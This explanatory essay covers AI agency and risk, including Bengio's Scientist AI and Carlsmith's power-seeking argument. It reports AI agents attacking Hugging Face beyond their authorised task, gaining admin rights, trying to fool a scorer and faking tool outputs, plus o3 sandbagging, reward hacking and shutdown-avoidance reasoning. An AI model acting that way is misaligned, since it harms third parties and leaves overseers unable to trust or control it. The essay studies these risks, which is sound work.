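In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early argument that developers could build powerful AI as a tool without agency. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which calculates a good route and displays it, leaving the driver to decide. An agent would calculate the route and then drive it. He proposed that a powerful AI tool would show people its best plan, the likely results and some alternatives, but would not carry out any plan itself.

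Requiring people to approve an AI tool's plans protects them only if they can judge those plans. A driver can see that a route leads into a lake, but a biologist can't tell everything a long DNA sequence will do by reading it. People who can't check a plan may approve it anyway, and the tool then has much the same effect as an agent.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) suggested many specialised systems instead of one general one. In this model, which he called comprehensive AI services, separate systems would translate texts, design chips or test software, each with a bounded task and budget, and others would develop new services. Together they could do whatever people want from a superintelligence, including improving AI, without any single system pursuing a long-term goal. Drexler allowed that agents could be one of these services.

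Somebody still has to connect the services, though, and if people hand that job to software, the whole collection may behave like an agent even if no part of it does. Companies have also moved towards general models that do most tasks, but they usually run many separate copies on limited jobs, which partly matches what Drexler described.

### The parts of Scientist AI

The most detailed proposal is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They say that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and affordances (actions through which a system can affect the world). A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but has almost no affordances. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could only report probabilities. They think removing one of the three conditions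 should be enough, but they restrict both goals and affordances in case one restriction fails.

One component, the world model, generates theories that explain the data through causes and effects. It weights each theory by

weight ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × P(data | theory)

so it prefers short theories that fit. The other component, the inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is true, averaged over the theories.

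Suppose a coding agent wants to delete a folder, and someone asks Scientist AI whether this would do serious harm. One theory is that the folder contains temporary files, which makes the chance of harm 1%. Another is that it contains customer records, which makes the chance 95%. Both fit the data equally well, but the second takes three more bits to state, so it gets one eighth of the weight. The probability of harm is

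8/9 × 0.01 + 1/9 × 0.95 = 0.11

A system that relied only on the most likely theory would report 1%. Scientist AI would report 11%, which might well be enough to stop the deletion.

Real questions involve too many theories to average exactly, so a neural network has to approximate the average. It can practise on cases generated from the theories. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, whose rules fit on a page although playing well takes a large network. If the world's rules are similarly short, a system might discover them from fairly few observations and then generate the rest of its training data itself. This would be a route to the understanding from limited data that Sutskever describes. But Scientist AI would have to discover the world's rules, whereas AlphaZero's developers gave it the rules of Go. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind have done less well when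 the system has to learn its world model, and that researchers have tried the inference methods only on short theories in particular fields.

### Removing goals and memory

Bengio and colleagues define a goal as a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A program that learns to sort photographs of cats and dogs by matching the evidence has no such preference, though it would have a slight one if its developers counted mistakes about cats twice. Scientist AI's training would reward only the best explanation of a fixed collection of data, so no outcome in the world would earn it a better score.

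The system would also have to avoid adopting the goals of the people whose writing it learns from. Its training data would therefore distinguish "someone wrote that X is true" from "X is true". The first is an observation, which could be explained by X being true, by the writer wanting to sell something, or by an honest mistake. The system would then treat a swindler's letter as a fact to explain, and if asked whether the letter's promises are true, it would not answer as a swindler would.

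Scientist AI would keep no memory between questions, so earlier questions would not affect its answers. An agent usually needs memory to follow a goal over time and keep track of its situation, so this design makes long-term scheming harder, though perhaps not impossible. The weights stay the same between questions and could store a goal. Someone could also include the history of earlier questions in a new one.

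A system without agency could still reason. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a Predictor can answer immediately or use an Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements much as a model writes a chain of thought. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might propose a sketch of a proof. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true, given the earlier ones, and averages over several explanations. A doubtful step therefore lowers the probability of the conclusion, whereas an ordinary chain of thought can sound equally confident at every step.

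### What LawZero has produced

In June 2025, Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea. LawZero (2025) said it was responding to evidence of deception and self-preservation in leading models. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported that the nonprofit had $30 million and more than a dozen researchers. Bengio described the aim as "pure knowledge machines". He said he wanted to demonstrate the method on open models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a system as large as the leading ones.

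By late 2026 LawZero had published mostly theory, and it does not appear to have released a working Scientist AI. Its research page describes experiments on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, and the model could usually identify the sentence. This result is relevant to whether a model might detect that it is in training, but the experiments don't test the Scientist AI design.

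The 2026 paper gives a formal argument for safety. But it only specifies what the step that separates facts from claims must do, and does not give a finished method for doing it. This gap is substantial because much of the design depends on that step, and most human writing mixes facts with claims. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero would use to train and evaluate core components at scale.

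### Whether goals could emerge anyway

A system trained only to predict might still acquire a goal. If that goal were the long-run accuracy of its predictions, for example, it could improve its accuracy by making the world more predictable. A network that learned to predict by pursuing some other goal might also score well in training.

Bengio and colleagues replied in 2025 that a theory containing a hidden agenda would be longer, and that ten extra bits would reduce its prior weight by a factor of 1,024. This is reasonable for the world model's explicit theories, but much less reassuring about the neural network that approximates the answers, because there is no explicit description of what its parameters do.

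The 2026 paper's central requirement for the network itself is consequence invariance, which means that training must never favour a predictor because of the effects its answers would have. Developers couldn't reward it for pleasing users, or even choose between two versions by which did better after release. They could still train it to predict the consequences of actions, as long as they didn't reward it for causing those consequences.

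Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, even after a safety check, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit. They then prove that at every stage of training

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss among untrained networks, whose weights are random. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

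They argue that R should be small because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a harmful plan would have to pass 20 safety checks, and a predictor has a 10% chance of underestimating the danger in each. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the plan passes all 20 is 0.1²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. But a predictor with a hidden goal wouldn't make independent mistakes, since one goal could produce all 20. The argument therefore depends on how rare such predictors are among accurate ones, and nobody has measured this. Sampling random networks wouldn't help, because hardly any would be accurate.

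The paper acknowledges that the theorem is simple algebra once one assumes a limit on C, and it gives reasons to think C is small but no proof. It also suggests testing whether anything that guides training, such as the gradients, helps to identify dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. If it does, training might find dangerous predictors by accident.

The argument still has some force, because reinforcement learning on long tasks directly rewards bringing about results, and consequence invariance removes that reward. A goal would have to appear without being useful in training, or as a by-product of something useful. A goal therefore seems less likely to appear than in a coding agent, but this does not show that the probability is as small as the formula can make it.

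### Predictions that change what they predict

Even an honest predictor can influence the world through its answers. Suppose people ask it how likely a bank is to fail and will publish the answer. If the answer is 90%, customers withdraw their money and the bank fails nine times out of ten. If the answer is 5%, they stay calm and the bank fails one time in 20. Both answers are accurate once published, so requiring accuracy doesn't settle which one the predictor gives. A hidden preference could determine the answer without making the predictor less accurate.

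Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. The system then does not need to consider the answer's effects, but the answer may be wrong if people do see it. The later design lets the Predictor estimate the effects of each possible announcement. Separate software then chooses among the announcements that would come true if made, using written criteria that people can audit, such as a preference for the less harmful result.

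With such a rule, the system would announce 5%, and most people would presumably approve. But it would be choosing a forecast for its effect on the bank. The design moves this choice out of the network and into code that people can read, which makes the choice easier to supervise but doesn't make the whole system neutral.

### A loop around the predictor

Turning a predictor into an agent takes little work. A program could run it in a loop, as coding agents do with language models, repeatedly querying it for the action that would best achieve a goal and carrying out that action. The program would supply the memory, goal and means of acting that the designers had left out.

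Bengio and colleagues describe this loop themselves and accept that someone could build it deliberately or by accident. They also accept that asking for plans can bring back some of the dangers of reward-seeking. A plan for almost any ambitious goal may involve acquiring money or avoiding interference, even if the system proposing it wants nothing.

Bengio and colleagues' main technical defence is to use Scientist AI as a guardrail, which checks answers and actions before they take effect. The 2026 version compares the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), if the system releases an answer with the log-odds if it withholds the answer. If releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the log-odds would rise from −6.9 to −4.6, a difference of 2.3. If the largest difference allowed were 1, the system would withhold the answer. Bengio and colleagues note that this assumes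 withholding is the cautious option. It may not be in a medical emergency, and they say such cases need separate analysis.

Guardrails also can't help if the person who builds the loop removes them, so Bengio and colleagues say that laws, treaties and the security of the system itself have to deal with misuse. The loop doesn't refute the claim that understanding can exist without agency, since the predictor on its own pursues nothing. But it does mean that anyone with a copy of the predictor is probably close to having a capable agent.

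LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that its safety argument doesn't cover agents built on the predictor, and that extending the work to agents is a focus of LawZero's current research. LawZero hopes that such an agent would have only goals that people had written down, and that an honest predictor would check each action. This aim is more modest than building AI without agency, and probably more practical.

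### Why developers might build agents anyway

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose to agents for two reasons. The more obvious is that customers want work done rather than advice on how to do it. An agent can finish a task of 200 two-second steps in under seven minutes. If a person spends a minute approving each step, the task takes more than three hours. A company that trusts the system will be tempted to stop requiring approval, especially if its competitors already have.

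Gwern's other argument is that agents will also become more intelligent, because they can choose what to learn and how to use their computation. Suppose a system has to find a compound's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 1,024 degrees, and each test shows only whether the compound has melted. If the system picks the temperatures, it can start at 512 and halve the range with each test, reaching a one-degree range in ten tests. If the temperatures are random, it will need about 2,000. Likewise, a system can do more with limited computation if it decides which lines of reasoning to continue.

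Bengio and colleagues have a good reply to part of this. Their system would propose experiments based on expected information gain, which is how much it expects a result to reduce its uncertainty. Testing the compound at 512 degrees gives one bit, while testing it at 1,000 gives about 0.16. People could then run the most informative safe experiment and return the result. The system would get nearly all the benefit of choosing its data without being able to act, at least when experiments are few and slow. An hour spent on approval barely delays a biologist who waits a month for cells to grow, but approving each test would greatly slow a software agent that runs thousands a day.

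In 2026, Bengio and colleagues responded by proposing that separate, audited software search databases and run programs for the Predictor. They would allow a tool only when it helps answer the current question more accurately, and any learned part that chooses tools would have to choose them to improve predictions. This answers the objection that a predictor must be cut off from new information. But the proposal rules out training the Predictor through interaction and feedback on results, so Scientist AI will fall behind if that kind of training produces much more capable systems.

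So far companies have mostly behaved as Gwern expected. Time's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reported in June 2025 that OpenAI, Google and others were investing heavily in agents, with the aim of creating virtual employees. Bengio called the choice between accepting agents and giving up AI's benefits a false one. He has a point about science, where programs like AlphaFold are very useful without acting. It is harder to see how a pure predictor could replace an employee. According to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio acknowledges that most leading laboratories still favour agents, under pressure to make immediate profits and cut costs.

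Companies may be more willing to use Scientist AI as a guardrail, because they could keep selling agents. But Bengio says the guardrail must be at least as intelligent as the agent it checks. If it used as much computation on each action, it would roughly double the cost of running the agent. A company would accept this cost more readily if accidents were expensive or the law required a guardrail, and if its competitors had to pay too. Bengio and colleagues think that only global coordination can remove the incentive to cut corners. After Anthropic's stock-market listing, Bengio urged companies, governments and AI employees to stop developing ever more capable systems, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

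## What each property adds to the risk, and what they add together

Agency, reasoning and understanding will usually occur in the same systems if companies keep building agents. Each property makes a system more useful but also adds a danger, and some dangers arise only when a system has all three. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face. Investigators have since read much of the agents' reasoning, so the attack is unusually good evidence of how the three properties combine.

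### Agency turns mistakes into actions

If a chatbot recommends a destructive command, its user can still catch the mistake, but a coding agent runs the command itself. Agency also helps a system correct its mistakes, but not the irreversible ones, and these add up as companies use agents more. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions per task, one action in 100,000 does serious damage, and a company runs 1,000 tasks a day. About one task in 500 will go badly wrong, which is two a day on average.

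Agency may also give a system reasons to work against people. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that capable agents would tend to protect themselves, gather resources and resist changes to their goals, almost regardless of what those goals were. These are instrumental goals, which an agent pursues only because they help it achieve other goals. An agent repairing a program can't finish if somebody shuts the agent down, and it will probably finish sooner with more computers. So it could have a reason to resist shutdown even if its goal is harmless and it doesn't fear death.

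The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts a power-seeking AI agent with a nuclear accident. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but a power-seeking agent might also try to stop the people dealing with it.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of Omohundro's claim in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simplified case, a robot can accept shutdown, which is one final state, or carry on and choose among k other final states. Suppose we draw the value of every final state at random in the same way. Each state is then equally likely to be the most valuable, so

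P(shutdown is the best outcome) = 1 / (k + 1)

With nine alternatives, shutdown is best for only 10% of possible goals, and a perfect planner with any other goal would avoid it. The actual theorem shows that when we swap the values of the states around, most of the resulting goals favour the choice that keeps more options open. This result doesn't need random draws.

But developers don't choose goals at random, so suppose training reliably gives shutdown a value of 0.95, while the values of the nine alternatives are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Shutdown is best when all nine are worth less than 0.95, which happens 63% of the time (0.95⁹), so a strong trained preference can reverse the result. With 90 alternatives the figure is only about 1%, so the preference must be stronger when an agent has more options.

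The theorem is also about perfect planners in small worlds they know completely, and Turner himself has cautioned against treating it as evidence about trained networks. It gives us a reason to look for instrumental goals, but only observation can show whether real agents have them.

### Reasoning finds shortcuts

A system that considers more options will find more ways to do a task well and more ways to cheat. Reinforcement learning that checks only results can strengthen this cheating, which researchers call reward hacking.

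OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack describes two examples from training. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not read. It found a way to copy the original from where the task kept it, and earned the reward. Another had to make a post on a practice social network show a particular time, though the site had no way to set one. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights and used them to change the time. In both cases, training made this kind of behaviour more likely. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack and found that such probing became more common as training went on.

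OpenAI can't punish every shortcut, because people often want efficient ones. A programmer who reuses an existing library instead of writing a new one is usually doing a good job. Whether a shortcut is good depends on what the person who set the task would accept, and a scoring program may have no information about that.

Reasoning also has a safety benefit, because it lets a model apply a rule to a case the rule's writers never imagined. Suppose a company tells an agent never to delete customer records. An agent that can think several steps ahead may notice that a harmless-looking clean-up script would delete them, and refuse to run it.

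### Understanding people does not mean caring about them

Many early stories about dangerous AI involve a machine that takes an instruction too literally. Better understanding should make this mistake less common. It also makes goals easier to specify, because a developer can ask a language model to be honest without first writing a mathematical definition of honesty.

But a system can know what people want without pursuing it. Carlsmith gives the example of a program that tries to lose at chess. Making the program more intelligent won't make it start trying to win or to reduce poverty, even after it learns what people mean by "good". Similarly, a swindler has to understand what his victims want in order to cheat them.

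Understanding can also include evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use, and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.83 and people had 0.92, where guessing scores 0.5. Newer models may well do better.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists a model's awareness of whether it is in training or deployment as a precondition for the danger Carlsmith describes. A model with this awareness could choose to behave well only when it thinks somebody is checking. Even if it has no such plan, evaluation awareness makes tests less informative, just as drivers' speeds past a visible camera are poor evidence of how fast they drive elsewhere.

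### Training models to reason about rules

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study of whether reasoning about rules makes models more honest. Scheming, where a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, is hard to observe directly, so Bronson Schoen and colleagues measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. In one example, o3 was about to answer chemistry questions when it read in a document that its developers would not deploy a model that did too well. It reasoned that it should get some answers wrong on purpose.

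The researchers wrote a short set of principles under which models must not take covert actions or strategically deceive people, and must report conflicts between rules rather than quietly settle them. They had o3 and o4-mini work through practice tasks with the principles in the prompt. They then trained the models on the good examples with the principles removed, so that the models would learn to recall and apply them on their own. They also used reinforcement learning to reward responses that followed the principles.

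Twenty-six evaluations, covering more than 180 environments, tested whether the training carried over to situations that differed from the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell by a factor of about 30 in both models, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, although some serious failures remained.

The trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. The researchers checked whether this affected behaviour by editing the models' chains of thought and letting the models continue. The models took covert actions less often when the edited reasoning stated that the situation was a test, and more often when it stated that the situation was real. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness explained part of the improvement.

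For example, suppose a model acts covertly in 20% of the situations it takes to be real and 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of all tests, researchers will measure a rate of 11%. If training does nothing except raise recognition to 95%, the measured rate will fall to 2.9%, even though the model would behave no better in real use.

However, o3's awareness of being tested probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Even if o3 never acted covertly in a test it recognised, the share of tests it failed to recognise would have to fall by about 97% to bring the rate of covert action from 13% to 0.4%. The study doesn't show how much of the improvement was real.

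A 2026 result suggests that written rules still help newer models. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often models break into systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the software and instructions from OpenAI's products, which tell it to stay within bounds, than when it ran with the brief, generic instructions OpenAI gives research models. The experiments changed both the software and the instructions, so they don't show how much the rules contributed. Evaluation awareness might also explain some of the drop.

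### Carlsmith's combined argument

Carlsmith's report for the foundation Open Philanthropy examines what could happen when a system has three properties together. Advanced capability means outperforming the best people at some task that gives significant power, such as hacking, persuasion or scientific research. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans based on a model of the world, which involves both agency and reasoning. Strategic awareness, a kind of understanding, means accurately grasping what the system would gain from having power over people.

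He estimated the chance that, by 2070, such systems will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Each estimate below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
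| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall figure from about 5% to more than 10%, but his note gives no new figures for the separate premises. He stressed that the numbers were unstable. When he tried low and high estimates for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He has since joined Anthropic, a company that builds the kind of systems he was writing about, to help design the character of its Claude models.

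The first two premises look more likely now than in 2021, because companies have built capable agents and are competing to sell them. If we raise both to 95% and keep the others unchanged, the product rises from 5.1% to 8.9%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the later premises, especially how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power and whether people would contain the damage.

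Eliezer Yudkowsky has called this method of forecasting the "multiple stage fallacy". People find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. To estimate the fifth premise, for example, Carlsmith has to picture a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, so many safeguards must have failed. Forecasters are also reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so they can reach a low overall probability just by including more premises. Six premises at 90% each multiply to 53%, and twelve multiply to 28%. The catastrophe could also happen even if one premise is false, for example if somebody builds a dangerous system out of curiosity rather than because of strong incentives.

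Carlsmith accepts these points as risks. Because of the last one, he treats his total as a lower bound and says he would add a percentage point or two. He replies that a forecast made in one step can hide how many separate things have to go wrong. He also restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He admits this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises. The argument is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for its total.

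### Aguirre's three properties

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, uses a different set of properties in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the danger is greatest in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car has a lot of autonomy, AlphaFold is highly intelligent in one narrow field, and a chatbot is general enough to discuss almost anything. Aguirre believes people can control systems strong in one or two of these properties. He proposes that safety requirements and legal liability increase as systems combine more of them, and that nobody build systems very strong in all three until people know how to control them.

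Aguirre's autonomy and intelligence correspond fairly well to Carlsmith's agentic planning and advanced capability. The main difference is the third property, which is generality for Aguirre and strategic awareness for Carlsmith. An agent that was superhuman at hacking but could do nothing else wouldn't be in Aguirre's most dangerous group, but it could be in Carlsmith's if it understood what it could do with control of a power grid. A very general agent without that understanding would be in Aguirre's group but not in Carlsmith's.

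Carlsmith's version probably describes the danger more precisely. Aguirre's is easier to use in regulation, because an inspector can more easily count the kinds of tasks a system can do than find out what it understands about power. Generality and an understanding of power also tend to occur together in language models, which learn about people and power from the same text that makes them general.

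### The attack on Hugging Face

ExploitGym tests whether a model can exploit a given flaw in a program. The agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, using only that flaw. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the test, with some safeguards switched off to measure what the models could do. Many of the 898 tasks turned out to be impossible, and OpenAI found 198 that no model had ever solved.

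The agents were supposed to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how one of them, stuck on an impossible task, found that it could leave messages in a software store that all the agents used. The agent asked for help, and others replied. About 1,200 agents eventually sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets for other organisations. They used access keys that people had accidentally published, discovered new security flaws, ran code on the company's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

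The agents attacked Hugging Face partly to look for clues about a scorer that didn't exist. They had already worked out, within hours, how to calculate the flag for any task without exploiting anything. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flag. Instead they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer.

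OpenAI's report emphasises that the agents were trying to steal solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Most agents seem to have had both motives. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' attempts. An AI system classified the agents' interests, and the investigators didn't have time to check the results carefully.

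### What each property contributed

Agency explains why the agents kept trying after ordinary methods had failed, and why their plans affected a real company. There is also some evidence of instrumental goals, as 66 of the same 100 agents showed a broader interest in gaining shared computers or access keys, often without a clear idea of how these would help.

But the agents did not always protect themselves. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts but might help the others. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This fits Omohundro's argument if the agent believed it had already failed and so had little left to protect. It is harder to explain why other agents spent effort helping strangers with different tasks. OpenAI suspects this came from training in which agents benefited from working together.

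Reasoning gave the agents time to look further. OpenAI found that agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to use the message board, and that 93% of the tasks discussed there came from the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up on the board. A long search is useful when a task has a solution, but when it has none, the only options left to find may be ones nobody intended.

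Understanding let the agents infer who else was using the software store, where useful data might be and how somebody might grade them. Many also understood that they were breaking the rules. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face. Another recognised that the attack was outside its task but wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found only a handful that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

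The agents' false belief about the scorer also made them more dangerous, because they were so good at acting on it, even though people often assume that a system becomes less dangerous when it misunderstands its situation.

The same abilities sometimes restrained the agents. One agent refused to join because it judged the activity malicious. Another blocked a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). The agent that proposed the email obeyed. These cases were rare, but they show that reasoning about rules could change what the agents did, even during the attack.

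No single property would have been enough. A chatbot with the same knowledge could only have reported that the task was impossible. An agent that reasoned poorly would probably have given up or repeated the same failed attempt, and one that understood less about software wouldn't have known where to look. The number of agents also mattered, and neither Carlsmith's three properties nor Aguirre's include it. Wijk and colleagues think the group did things that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have done alone.

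### What OpenAI failed to foresee

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. The first came during training in May, when an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note asking other agents to upload it. By 26 May agents had used the software store to reach the internet, and an internal team had noticed some of this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

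On 4 July the agents used the store so heavily that it broke down. Investigators found that the agents had gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI fixed that weakness and restarted its tests on 7 July, but its incident response leaders hadn't realised how important the message board was. The agents built a new one the next day.

OpenAI seems to have treated these events mainly as security faults, but they were also evidence of how its agents tended to behave. Closing one route doesn't solve the problem if training has rewarded agents for finding another. OpenAI now says some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The agents also wrote openly about what they were doing, and OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Calling the systems agents doesn't make them responsible for any of this, since OpenAI trained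 them, gave them impossible tasks and decided to restart the tests.

### What the case cannot show

The attack doesn't show that AI systems are trying to take power from people. Later evidence shows that many agents knew they had no permission, so a Hugging Face employee's early comment that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026) now looks too generous. But the evidence doesn't suggest that the agents wanted to do damage. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks and only rarely about hiding from people. In Carlsmith's terms, they sought control of computers to pass a test, and there is little sign that they understood or wanted power over humans.

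The investigation also had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and couldn't run the research model. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They did not study how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Our information about the training comes from OpenAI itself.

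The transcripts may not be completely reliable. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs that an agent had faked a tool's output in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All of these cases seemed to be small experiments, but they make OpenAI's statement less reassuring.

It is also hard to say how typical the attack was. OpenAI calls it an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. In its summary, OpenAI also says the research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so unusual size doesn't explain the attack. But The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments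 or faked results. The individual behaviours are therefore not rare, even if this combination was. In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one we will get.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue against this kind of alarm in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes could do serious harm. They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a system can be very capable yet unable to do much harm if people limit its access, audit it and keep the ability to stop it. They favour measures that make society more resilient over attempts to prevent a superintelligence.

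Parts of the Hugging Face case support them. The agents exploited ordinary weaknesses, such as published access keys and a service that too many programs shared. Better security would have stopped many of their steps, and Hugging Face cut off their access within days. The product safeguards that OpenAI left out would probably have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

But slow adoption gave no protection here, because the main model was an unreleased prototype and the harm came from a test. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a system with a serious tendency to misbehave would usually reveal it in less important work before anybody trusted it with more. This happened from May onwards, but OpenAI restarted the tests anyway. Their argument therefore depends on people recognising a warning and being willing to accept a delay. Similarly, Carlsmith gave his fourth premise only 65% partly because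 he expected a good number of smaller failures to come first and thought people might respond to them.

In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project replied that people already adopt AI much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, often without their employers' permission. In a later joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two sides agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until it reaches a strong form of general intelligence, and that such a system would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. They still disagree about how soon that could happen, and so about how much time people will have to learn from smaller failures.
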